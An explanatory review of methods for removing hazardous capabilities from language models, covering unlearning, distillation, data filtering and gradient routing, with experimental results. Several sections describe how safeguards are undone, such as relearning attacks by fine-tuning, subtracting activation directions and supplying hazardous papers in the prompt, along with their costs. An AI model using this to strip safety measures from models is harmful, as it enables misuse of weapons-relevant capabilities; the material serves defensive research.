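# Distillation and partial retraining as remedies for hazardous capabilities in trained language models

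## The hazard, the options and how robustness is measured

Distillation and partial retraining are ways to remove a dangerous capability from a language model after training, at less cost than training a replacement. Large language models learn from enormous amounts of text, mostly from the web, and some of that text could help a person make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Developers test their models for such capabilities, and by 2025 several had models that came close to the developers' own thresholds for concern. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) collects the developers' statements about these models. Google DeepMind wrote that revisions of Gemini 2.5 Pro might within months give novices seriously harmful help. Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 would significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain or make weapons. OpenAI,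 as a precaution, treated ChatGPT Agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

A developer in this position owns a model that took a great deal of computing power (compute, for short) to train, and wants one part of it gone. The remedies differ mostly in how much of the training they repeat. Roughly from cheapest to most expensive:

1. Unlearning is brief further training meant to remove the capability from the existing model. It leaves most of the model's weights, the numbers that training sets, close to where they were.
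2. Continued pretraining means training the finished model further on general text, after a filter has taken out the hazardous material. The hope is that the capability fades as other learning overwrites it.
3. Rewinding means going back to a checkpoint, a copy of the weights saved partway through training, and training forward again without the hazardous data. The price depends on how far back the developer goes.
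4. Distillation into a partly randomised student begins with unlearning. The developer then damages a copy of the unlearned model by mixing random noise into its weights, and trains the copy to reproduce the unlearned model's outputs.
5. Distillation into a fresh student is the same procedure with a student whose weights start entirely from random values.
6. Full retraining starts again from nothing on filtered data. The result, the filtered model, is the standard for judging everything above it.

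The order can change, since rewinding to a very early checkpoint may take more compute than repairing a lightly damaged copy. Besides compute, full retraining requires filtering the training data. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's account of its safety plans, points out that this means classifying every piece of data as harmful or harmless, which is expensive and probably somewhat inaccurate.

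### Unlearning and its losses

Unlearning needs two collections of text. The forget set holds examples of the capability to remove, such as virology papers, and the retain set holds examples of what the model should keep, such as encyclopedia articles. Both sets are only samples. Nobody can list every document that taught a model virology, so the method has to generalise from the forget set to the rest of the topic.

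*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) defines unlearning by comparison with a model trained without any examples of the unwanted behaviour. Let $D$ be the training data, $S^{\text{full}}$ all the examples of that behaviour in $D$, and $S$ the forget set, which is a part of $S^{\text{full}}$. If $A(D)$ is the model that training on $D$ produces, unlearning succeeds when its result is statistically indistinguishable from $A(D \setminus S^{\text{full}})$. Older work on privacy, where a person asks a company to delete their records, has the narrower target $A(D \setminus S)$, which the paper proposes calling "untraining". The narrower target is close to useless for a hazardous capability, because a model retrained without a thousand particular virology papers would learn much the same virology from the others.

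*Position* (2026), a paper on the overuse of the word "unlearning", points out that if retraining is the reference, a method that imitates it must also remove anything useful the model learned from the forget data. On this view, a method that deliberately keeps that useful knowledge is a kind of suppression or editing. Methods for hazardous capabilities usually try to keep it by using a retain set, but the field still calls them unlearning.

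Each of these methods trains the model further to lower a number called the loss. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) uses three such methods.

Gradient difference reverses ordinary training on the forget set and continues it on the retain set:

$$L(\theta) = -L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\, L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, and both terms are cross-entropy, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Lee and colleagues weight the terms equally. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, adjust the coefficient $\alpha$. At zero, the method becomes plain gradient ascent, with nothing to protect the rest of the model. The forget term has no lower bound, so training can keep reducing it indefinitely. In one of Lee and colleagues'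 tests, which used Korean text as a stand-in for the hazard, the loss on Korean rose from about 3.5 to about 35. A model that gave equal probability to every token in the vocabulary, roughly 256,000 tokens, would have a loss of about 12.5, so the unlearned model had gone well beyond ignorance of Korean and was confidently predicting the wrong tokens.

Entropy maximisation aims at ignorance directly. It pushes the model's predictions on the forget set towards the uniform distribution, in which every token is equally likely:

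$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{uniform}}(\theta) + L_{\text{retain}}(\theta)$$

The first term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution $q$ lies from another, $p$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The sum runs over every token $v$ in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it grows large when $q$ gives little probability to tokens that are likely under $p$. It cannot fall below zero, so training that minimizes it has a natural stopping point. In the same Korean test, minimizing it brought the model's loss to about 12.4, almost exactly the value for guessing evenly across the vocabulary.

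Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations, the vectors of numbers that pass from layer to layer inside the model. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) gives the loss in full:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{forget}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \|M_\theta(t) - c\,u\|^2\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \text{retain}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{L_x}\sum_{t \in x} \|M_\theta(t) - M_{\text{ref}}(t)\|^2\Big]$$

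Here $M_\theta(t)$ is the activation for token $t$ at a chosen layer, $M_{\text{ref}}(t)$ is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original model, and $L_x$ is the number of tokens in the text $x$. The target for the forget set is $c\,u$, where $u$ is a random direction of length one and $c$ sets the target's length. According to *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), the entries of $u$ are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the target then stays fixed. The second term keeps the activations on retained text as they were in the original model.

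*Forget What Comes Next* (2026) gives the example of a model that should forget that a father was a florist and a mother a game developer. If RMU sends every token of that text to the same vector, the later layers receive identical input for both parents and can no longer tell their jobs apart. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* describes the method as very sensitive to keywords in practice. Once a hazardous concept appears in a prompt, the activations for all later tokens are distorted. This disrupts the model's processing but can leave the hazardous knowledge intact.

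### Distillation

In distillation, a student model learns from the outputs of a teacher model. Both process the same text, and at every position the teacher gives a probability for each token that might come next. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce the forward KL divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \parallel q)$, where $p$ is the teacher's distribution and $q$ is the student's. Developers already routinely use distillation to turn large models into smaller ones that are cheaper to run.

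Distillation is of interest as a remedy because the student may not learn what the teacher has unlearned. If the teacher has unlearned virology, its predictions on virology papers contain little information about virology, and a student with random starting weights has almost no other source for it. This can hold even when the training text includes the hazardous documents, as Lee and colleagues' text did, because the student trains on the teacher's probabilities for the next token and never on the token that actually follows. It doesn't hold for a student that starts from the original model's weights, which already contain the virology.

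### Behaviour and latent capability

A latent capability is one that a model no longer shows but can regain with little training. Lee and colleagues showed clearly that a model's behaviour can be a poor guide to its latent capabilities. They trained an original model until its outputs almost exactly matched those of a filtered model, but it still relearned the filtered-out material much faster than the filtered model learned it.

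Two models that behave alike can differ in this way because unlearning determines how high the loss on the forget set is at the end, while the speed of relearning depends on how steeply the loss falls from there, which is a separate property of the weights. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) states formally that a low probability for the forbidden text does not ensure a small gradient, so a few training steps can still change the model a lot. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes RMU's vulnerability to its training signal, which falls largely along the principal directions of the activations (those in which they vary most), where changes are easy to reverse.

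Under Deeb and Roger's strict criterion, unlearning removes a fact only if the resulting weights contain no information about it. For example, the World Health Organization dates from 1948. If unlearning had removed that fact, nobody could tell from the weights alone whether the true date was 1948 or 1949. In symbols, with $Y$ for the answer and $U(\theta)$ for the weights after unlearning, the mutual information $I(U(\theta), Y)$ is zero. Nobody can calculate that for a real language model, so experimenters attack the model to try to recover the fact.

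### The relearning attack

In a relearning attack, the experimenter fine-tunes the model (trains it further for a short time) on the removed material and tracks how fast the capability returns. The size of an attack is usually measured in steps (updates of the weights) or tokens of training text. The outcome also depends on the learning rate, which sets how large each update is. Too low a rate makes learning slow, and too high a rate ruins the model, so a fair test must try several rates, as a real attacker would. Lee and colleagues ran each attack for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens for Korean and 2 million for arithmetic, at ten learning rates from 0.000001 to 0.001. They measured the model every five steps and reported the best score that any of the ten runs had reached by that point.

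Attacks in the literature differ in size by orders of magnitude. O'Brien and colleagues compared ten earlier works on models of at least a billion parameters and found that the longest attack in each ranged from 8 to 3,000 steps. Their own attack, the largest of these, ran for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. It took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 chips, which is within reach of a modest budget. Saying that a model is "robust to relearning" therefore means very little without giving the number of steps.

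A score that rises during an attack is also hard to interpret, because the attack may have uncovered knowledge that was still there or taught the model the subject again. Deeb and Roger object that relearning time alone gives no reliable baseline for telling these apart. Their solution is to split the removed facts into independent groups, retrain the model on four groups (628 questions) and test it on a fifth (157 questions) that the attacker never sees. Learning the date of one event should not help with the date of another, so any recovery on the fifth group suggests that the facts were still hidden in the weights. They report a recovery rate, which is the unlearned model's accuracy on the fifth group after retraining divided by the original model's accuracy after the same retraining. The other solution is to run the same attack on a filtered model, whose gains must come from the attack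 itself, apart from anything the filter missed.

### What the scores measure

Most experiments on realistic hazards use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, assembled 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, computer security and chemistry, at a cost of more than $200,000. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25%. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of dangerous knowledge, because publishing the dangerous knowledge itself would be hazardous. To check the proxy, Li and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they judged too sensitive to publish. Their models scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning.

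They say a low score suggests that a model lacks the knowledge to help with an attack, but a model with a high score may still be unable to put the knowledge together into working steps.

WMDP is flawed even as a test of knowledge, because many of its questions can be answered without knowing the subject. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the biology questions. Three language models that saw only the answer options scored between 50% and 55%, and all three got the same 405 questions right, nearly a third of the total. Removing those leaves 868 harder questions, on which their unfiltered model scored 43%, down from 53% on the full set. They also built a version in which the model rates each answer separately, without seeing the others. Other benchmarks have the same flaw. *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (2025)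 reports that reasoning models still do well on modern benchmarks from the options alone, sometimes by shallow shortcuts and sometimes by inferring the missing question. A remedied model that scores 35% or 40% on WMDP's full biology set may therefore know almost nothing about the subject, and small differences in that range deserve little weight.

Damage to a model's other abilities is usually measured by the change in its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge across 57 subjects. Because the score is an average, it can hide large losses in a few subjects. Li and colleagues' own unlearning method, a forerunner of RMU called CUT, lowered one 7-billion-parameter model's MMLU score only from 58.5% to 57.0%, yet its scores in virology and computer security fell steeply. Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, measured the same kind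 of spillover through perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting a text. After RMU, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model predicted Wikipedia text as well as before, but its perplexity had grown about 10,000-fold on the hazardous texts and about 100-fold on harmless texts from the same fields. To separate such nearby losses from general ones, O'Brien and colleagues report high-school and college biology apart from the 53 MMLU subjects furthest from their filter. Strong models also now score close to the ceiling on older benchmarks, so a capable model could lose much of its ability on difficult problems and still do well on the original MMLU. *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026) describes the usual response, a harder release such as MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question.

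### Robustness recovered

Shah and colleagues state the ideal for any remedy: restoring a suppressed capability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. A filtered model is the nearest thing to such a model that anyone can build, so the ideal turns into a comparison that experimenters can run. They attack the unlearned model, the filtered model and the remedied model in the same way, and see where the remedied one falls between the other two. Lee and colleagues express the result as a fraction, the robustness recovered:

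$$\text{robustness recovered} = \frac{P_{\text{remedy}} - P_{\text{unlearning}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearning}}}$$

$P$ is performance on the hazardous task after the attack. In a hypothetical example, a model that has only been through unlearning scores 60% on WMDP after 500 steps of relearning, a filtered model scores 35%, and a distilled student scores 45%. The student has recovered (45 − 60) / (35 − 60) = 0.6 of the available robustness. The formula also works with losses, where higher numbers mean less capability, because the signs cancel. Comparing this fraction with the remedy's compute share (its training compute divided by that of full retraining) shows how much robustness a developer gets for the compute used.

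The fraction applies only to one attack of one length. If the attack goes on long enough, every model learns the material and the denominator approaches zero. Suppose that after a much longer attack the same three models score 62%, 56% and 59%. The fraction is now 0.5, which looks like a similar result, but the denominator is only six points, so a two-point error in the student's score would change the fraction by about 0.33. A value of 1 means that the student is as hard to retrain as the filtered model, but it may still be unsafe, because some attackers may have the resources to retrain even the filtered model. A remedy that ruined the model could also score very well, so the fraction is useful only alongside a measure of what the model has kept.

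### Released weights and monitored access

This matters most when other people hold the weights. Once a developer has published them or a thief has copied them, anyone with the files can fine-tune the model for as long as they like, and the developer can't monitor them or recall the copies. The attacker may then be limited more by data than by compute. O'Brien and colleagues note that someone able to run a hundred steps of fine-tuning can almost certainly run thousands, while good hazardous training text takes expert labour to assemble. They leave open how much of it an attacker would need.

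When a developer serves a model through an interface it controls, users send prompts and receive answers but have no access to the weights. The developer can screen prompts and answers, restrict the model to vetted customers, or cut off an account. Shah and colleagues therefore see value in partial suppression for closed models, since anything that makes the capability harder to restore lowers the risk. The exception is a service that lets customers fine-tune the model on their own data, because fine-tuning even on data that looks harmless can remove safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues also see robustness as useful evidence for closed models, because a developer has better grounds for claiming that the capability is absent if the model resists many kinds of tampering.

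A model that resists relearning can still use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. The filtered models that O'Brien and colleagues tested had learned little about biological threats in training, but they did well on questions about the subject when the prompt included a passage containing the answer. A developer that runs the interface may notice such a prompt, but it cannot see the prompts people use when they run released weights themselves.

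## What unlearning alone and full retraining achieve in experiments

Robustness recovered places a remedy on a scale from unlearning alone to a filtered model. Researchers have attacked both kinds of model many times since 2024. After unlearning alone, the removed knowledge usually returns within a few dozen fine-tuning steps. Filtered models resist fine-tuning for hundreds or thousands of steps, depending on the filter and the test. Even so, by one estimate, an attacker with suitable data could undo the filtering's effect in the best-known filtered language model for less than $100.

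### Relearning after unlearning alone

Deeb and Roger tested their attack on Llama 3 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The attack retrains a model on some of the removed facts and tests it on others. They used three sets of facts the model had learned in pretraining: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions sorted into unrelated categories, and a version of WMDP without its overlapping questions. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, and they tuned each so that the model lost at most 5% of its accuracy on retained material. The recovery rate on these facts was at least 88% for every method.

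Deeb and Roger increased the strength of RMU until accuracy on retained material fell to 25%, and the attack still recovered most of the event years. A developer therefore can't make this kind of unlearning robust just by accepting more damage to the model's other abilities.

Deeb and Roger also tested facts that the model had learned only through fine-tuning, the birth years of invented people. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but dropped below 35% for the other two methods. They suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that later training can easily reverse. Unlearning benchmarks that teach a model invented facts and then remove them may therefore overstate how well a method removes knowledge from pretraining.

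Because the birthdays were invented, Deeb and Roger could check how much a model learns from the attack itself. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after the same retraining, so it learned very little. They also tested the attack on a model whose weights were guaranteed to still contain the facts, by storing the birthdays in the first half of the layers and running the unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy fell to 35%, and the attack quickly restored it to 83%.

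*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* tested much smaller attacks on Zephyr-7B, a 7-billion-parameter chat model. It compared RMU with negative preference optimisation (NPO), which trains a model away from unwanted answers, and with ordinary refusal training as a control. The original model scored 64.4% on the WMDP biology questions.

| WMDP biology accuracy | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
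|---|---|---|---|
| Before any attack | 29.9% | 29.5% | 27.9% |
| After fine-tuning on 5 forget-set examples | 62.4% | 47.4% | 57.3% |
| After fine-tuning on 10 retain-set examples | 61.6% | 52.7% | 57.0% |
| After removing directions from the activations | 64.7% | 45.1% | 50.7% |

The retain-set examples have no overlap with the forget set, so ten of them can hardly have taught the model hazardous biology. Training on a thousand of them restored the original score for all three methods. The last row involves no training. At each layer, the attacker computes the average difference between the original and the unlearned model's activations and subtracts that direction while the model runs. This completely undid RMU's unlearning, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. NPO was more resistant, but it had already lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 52.1%, while RMU lowered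 it by one point. Hazardous knowledge returned more fully after RMU, which was designed to remove it, than after plain refusal training.

### Methods built to resist relearning

Several later methods are designed to slow relearning. Tamper-resistant safeguards (TAR) simulate fine-tuning attacks during training and train the model to resist them, which takes a lot of compute. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which is added to other methods, steers training towards weights around which the loss is flat, so that small changes to the weights have little effect. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that negative preference optimisation (NPO) with SAM matches TAR's robustness and runs much faster.

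Neither TAR nor NPO with SAM lasts long against a competent attacker. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) applied nine methods to Llama 3.1 8B, then attacked the results at five learning rates. At a rate of 0.000001, TAR looked excellent, with a WMDP biology score of 31% after 510 steps, up only slightly from 29%. At ten times that rate, the score reached 64% in 66 steps, and all nine methods failed within 23 to 70 steps, with final scores between 61% and 64%. NPO lasted 40 steps alone and 43 with SAM. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also found SAM's benefit inconsistent. Its own method, however, which works on the minor directions of the activations, lowered accuracy after relearning on all three of its datasets.

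Rosati and colleagues explain why such delays are fragile with a standard result about optimisation. If the loss is smooth and convex (bowl-shaped), the best method that uses only gradients is guaranteed to come within $\epsilon$ of the lowest loss once the number of steps $k$ satisfies

$$k \geq \sqrt{\frac{2L\,\|\theta_0 - \theta_*\|^2}{\epsilon}} - 1$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the weights the attacker starts from, $\theta_*$ is the weights that minimise the attacker's loss, and $L$ measures how sharply the loss can curve. A defender can try to increase the distance between the two sets of weights or the curvature. The distance is small for a pretrained model, whose weights already lie close to good solutions for most tasks, and gradient ascent has not usefully increased it. High curvature forces the attacker to take smaller steps. Rosati and colleagues raise the curvature in their own method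 by enlarging certain components of the weight matrices and adding layers that cancel the effect on the model's output. They then prove that an attacker who knows enough about the defence can undo it and a broad class of similar ones, with an amount of work that grows only in proportion to the model's size. Real models do not have convex losses, so the formula is only a guide. Still, it suggests why retraining might succeed where these methods fail, since a model that never learned the material plausibly starts further from $\theta_*$.

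*Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) tested its own method and earlier ones against 200 steps of fine-tuning, and none was robust. Its method held up best when the fine-tuning text came from Wikipedia, but failed when the text came from harmless virology and biology papers. A developer that controls the weights can lower the hazardous score again by adding the original unlearning update to the fine-tuned model. This could help a company that sells fine-tuning as a service, but it would not protect published weights.

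The newest results look better, though the attacks are small. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) fine-tuned Zephyr-7B on 60 samples of the removed material, compared with the 24,453 documents in the WMDP biology forget set. Accuracy on the biology questions rose to 63% with NPO alone, but only to 36% with the paper's method added. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) reports that adding its method to RMU reduced recovery in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model after both harmful and harmless fine-tuning. Until someone tests these methods over thousands of fine-tuning steps at several learning rates, the safe assumption is still that a few dozen steps can reverse unlearning when it is used alone.

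### Filtering whole documents

The main evidence on full retraining comes from O'Brien and colleagues, who trained models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered reference models in Lee and colleagues' distillation study had at most 500 million. O'Brien and colleagues trained each model on 500 billion tokens of web text in pretraining, then on 50 billion tokens in mid-training, a late stage that adds selected high-quality and specialist data. The models differed only in how their training data was filtered.

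The full filter has two stages. The first flags any document containing at least two key terms from a blocklist, which a language model compiled from the WMDP biology forget set. The remaining documents, about 91%, go straight into the training data. In the second stage, a small classifier, fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents, selects which flagged documents to remove. The classifier used about 0.83% as much compute as training the model. The whole filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 chips.

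The strong filter in O'Brien and colleagues' study drops every flagged document without using the classifier, which removes 8.42% of pretraining documents and 9.36% of mid-training documents. The weak filter treats the pretraining data the same way but uses the classifier in mid-training, where it removes 4.96% of documents and replaces them with flagged documents that the classifier approved. Neither filter caused a visible loss of unrelated abilities.

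Before any attack, filtering was not clearly better than methods that need less compute. The main alternative was circuit breaking, which trains small add-on weights until hazardous text produces activations at right angles to the original ones. Circuit breaking suppressed hazardous knowledge more than filtering did on the harder multiple-choice questions. Filtering did better when the model had to rate each answer separately, and the filtered models scored at chance in that format.

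O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned each model for two passes through the forget set, twice by updating all the weights and twice by updating only small adapters. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of fine-tuning, more than ten times as much as the circuit-breaking models. Circuit breaking did better only when the attacker perturbed the model's activations directly and scored it on multiple-choice questions. This attack failed when the model rated each answer separately, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the filtered models general tricks for answering multiple-choice questions.

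The contrast was even plainer when O'Brien and colleagues repeated the procedure with harmless text from Wikipedia. The circuit-breaking models quickly recovered their hazardous knowledge, while the filtered models' scores did not change. Fine-tuning on text that contains no hazardous biology can restore access to knowledge already in a model but cannot add what is missing. A company that adapts a released model to its own documents could therefore remove a safeguard by accident.

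In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that an attack of 10,000 steps, which they take as roughly the length needed to restore the lost performance, requires close to ten hours on a single H200 chip, or about $50. Their figure assumes that the attacker already has a suitable dataset, and O'Brien and colleagues think obtaining one may be the harder part.

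The models from O'Brien and colleagues were also weak by the standards of the time. They had no instruction training, and the researchers stopped when the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP biology.

### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or discard a whole text, even when only one sentence of it matters. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried filtering individual tokens instead. They used medicine as a stand-in for a hazardous subject and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. A classifier marked each medical token in the training data. In one version, loss masking, the marked tokens stay in the model's input, but the model isn't trained to predict them. In the other, removal, a placeholder also replaces them in the input.

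They measured the effect as a slowdown in compute:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{C}{C_{\text{unfiltered}}(\ell)}$$

$C$ is the compute used to train the filtered model, $\ell$ is its loss on medical text, and $C_{\text{unfiltered}}(\ell)$ is the compute at which an unfiltered model reaches the same loss. At 1.8 billion parameters, the slowdown was more than 7,000 for token removal and about 30 for document filtering. The model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size. The filtered models scored near chance on two medical exam benchmarks and did slightly worse on biology, but not noticeably worse on other subjects.

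The slowdown measures how little medicine a model learned in pretraining, but it greatly overstates how hard the subject is to teach afterwards. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned their 1.8-billion-parameter models on medical papers until the models matched the unfiltered model's loss. Document filtering needed 1.5 times as many tokens as RMU, loss masking 3 times and token removal 13 times. A factor of thousands in pretraining became a factor of about ten in relearning. One likely reason is that the attacker doesn't have to repeat pretraining. The filtered model has already learned English and a good deal of biology, so the attacker can train it on medicine alone.

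The figure of 1.5 for document filtering is also far from the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues found. The two studies differ in subject, model size, the method they compared with filtering, and how they tested recovery, so neither number measures how much filtering adds over unlearning in general. A remedy needs to be compared with a model trained on filtered data in the same setting.

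Rathi and Radford found that token removal made a model easier to control when the removed subject came up. After the same refusal training, the model with medical tokens removed refused medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model and still answered ordinary ones. The document-filtered model generalised badly, refusing ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

### Labelling errors

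Filters miss some hazardous text and discard some harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately accepted discarding more harmless text. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the O'Brien classifier catches 98% of its target at 44% precision, so more than half of the documents it flags are harmless.

Hazardous text that the classifier misses is worse for safety. Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their classifier's labels and retrained models of up to 521 million parameters. When the error rate was already low, even a slight increase made filtering much less effective. A developer can compensate by setting the classifier to remove even slightly suspicious text. This worked in Rathi and Radford's tests, and larger models could still learn the permitted subjects from the remaining text, but removing more text also made the models worse at those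 subjects.

Rathi and Radford raise the possibility that a sufficiently capable model could learn a dangerous skill from the few samples the filter misses. The benefit of filtering would then stop growing with model size at some point and start to shrink. They saw no sign of this, but their largest model was small.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Another approach keeps the hazardous data in training and controls where the model stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues' version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), reserves a small part of the network for the hazardous subject. In one experiment this was one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 4,096 hidden units in each layer. Training then treats each example according to its label:

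- On an example labelled hazardous, the whole network makes the prediction, but only the reserved weights change.
- On an example labelled safe, the reserved weights are switched off, so the rest of the network learns to manage without them.
- On an unlabelled example, training proceeds as usual.

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

Shilov and colleagues trained versions of a 254-million-parameter model on the English Wikipedia, treating biology as the hazardous knowledge. They then fine-tuned each safeguarded version on equal parts of biology and other text until it predicted biology as well as a version with no safeguard. The RMU version needed 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. A version trained without articles labelled biology needed 325 steps, and one trained without medicine, chemistry and earth science articles as well needed 350. The SGTM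 version also needed 350, but it was slightly worse overall, equivalent to losing 5% or 6% of the training compute.

The method is attractive because it tolerates missing labels. Once the reserved weights begin to specialise, unlabelled examples of the same subject mostly change those weights too. Shilov and colleagues measured this in a 64-million-parameter model trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the subject to remove. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After the reserved weights were removed, the model performed as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, less than 1% of the unlabelled amount. A filter that missed the same text would have left all of it in the training data. The leakage was smaller in larger models, but the largest in this test had 64 million parameters.

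Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a related method, gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), in models of up to 5 billion parameters. GRAM adds a small module for each sensitive subject to every layer. Text on that subject always updates its module but updates the shared weights only some of the time (half the time in the main experiment). Deleting a module removes the model's knowledge of that subject, so a single training run can produce one model with virology knowledge for vetted laboratories and another without it for everyone else. In an 800-million-parameter model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, GRAM came close to matching models trained separately on filtered data, both in the knowledge it kept and in the knowledge it removed.

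GRAM removed more capability than filtering when labels were scarce. Roland and colleagues report a compute ratio, the share of ordinary training an unfiltered model needs to reach the same loss, so a lower ratio means less capability. With half of the training data unlabelled, the ratio on the removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for filtering. A model at 0.60 is still quite capable in those subjects, so GRAM is better seen as a way to limit the damage from poor labelling than as a way to remove a capability thoroughly.

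GRAM also resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while the same fine-tuning mostly reversed an entropy-maximising unlearning method. But the attack used only about half a million tokens, and O'Brien and colleagues used roughly 600 times as many, so it is unknown whether GRAM would resist a determined attacker for as long as filtering would.

SGTM and GRAM must be applied from the start of training, so neither can remove a hazardous capability from a model that is already trained. A developer who has decided to retrain anyway can use either one instead of filtering the training data, and will also have a copy of the model that still has the capability.

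### Model size and durability

Frontier models are far larger than any of these, so it matters whether filtering becomes more or less durable as models grow. Maiwald and colleagues tested this on protein language models, which learn from amino acid sequences instead of text and which developers typically release with open weights. They trained models from 8 million to 3 billion parameters on about 315 billion tokens each, with and without viral proteins in the data, and then fine-tuned the filtered models on the withheld viral proteins.

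Filtering removed more capability from larger models. On a test of how mutations change a protein's function, it made a statistically significant difference only at 650 million parameters and above. Performance on non-viral proteins barely changed. Larger models also needed more compute to recover fully. Full recovery in predicting hidden parts of viral proteins took at most 0.44 exaFLOPs (an exaFLOP is $10^{18}$ arithmetic operations) at 150 million parameters, 4.1 to 4.6 at 650 million, and 14 to 24 at 3 billion.

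At every model size, recovery cost less than $80 in computing and took no more than 1.4 billion tokens, under half a percent of what the model had seen in pretraining. A shortage of data might protect a filtered language model, but it offers little protection here because viral protein sequences are mostly public. Maiwald and colleagues conclude that filtering alone is not a robust safeguard for the kind of model they studied.

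Fine-tuning on harmless data also restored more of the filtered capability than it did for O'Brien and colleagues. Training the 3-billion-parameter filtered model on mutation data from non-viral proteins closed 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model on viral proteins. The unfiltered model also gained from this training, so it stayed ahead. Wikipedia text has little to do with virology, but learning the effects of mutations in one protein evidently helps a model predict them in another. Filtering is likely to be weakest where the permitted data trains the same skill as the removed data.

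The studies appear to disagree about scale. Rathi and Radford found that larger models need a smaller share of their pretraining compute to recover, with the share falling faster for RMU than for filtering. Maiwald and colleagues found that the share, measured in tokens, grows with model size. Much of the disagreement may come from how much training data the models received. Rathi and Radford followed the usual practice of giving larger models more data, so the compute needed to recover could rise slowly and still shrink as a share of the total. Maiwald and colleagues gave every model the same amount. Roland and colleagues found that GRAM and filtering both held up better in larger models, but they kept the attack at half a million tokens while the training data grew. The absolute amount of retraining matters most to an attacker, and only the protein study measures it directly. In that study,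 the amount is very low for small models and rises with model size.

### Hazardous knowledge supplied in the prompt

Full retraining does not stop a model from using hazardous information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that a language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was hard for a non-expert but trivial with the abstract at hand. Adding circuit breaking to a model trained on filtered data largely kept it from using the abstracts and also helped against prompts with worked examples. The two defences complement each other because filtering keeps the knowledge out of the weights, while circuit breaking disrupts the model's handling of the subject when it appears.

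That combination failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, as did every other defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested. They point out that someone who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model may add little. A developer that runs the model itself could even make use of this weakness by connecting a filtered model to a database of sensitive research for vetted users only.

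Filtering also seems to work better for removing knowledge than for preventing behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested models that another group had trained on data filtered for toxic and harmful content, and these did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They hypothesise that precise scientific facts come from a small set of documents that a filter can find, whereas a model needs no particular knowledge to be toxic or compliant.

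## What each option costs in compute

A developer has to train twice to get a filtered model. The options between unlearning and full retraining can save some of that compute. The developer can calculate a first estimate of the savings from the size of the model and of its training data.

### The standard estimate

When a model processes a token, each of its $N$ parameters is used in about one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass requires about $2N$ operations. Training adds a backward pass, which calculates how the loss depends on each activation and on each weight. These two calculations each require about as many operations as the forward pass, so training takes about $6N$ operations per token, or $6ND$ for $D$ tokens.

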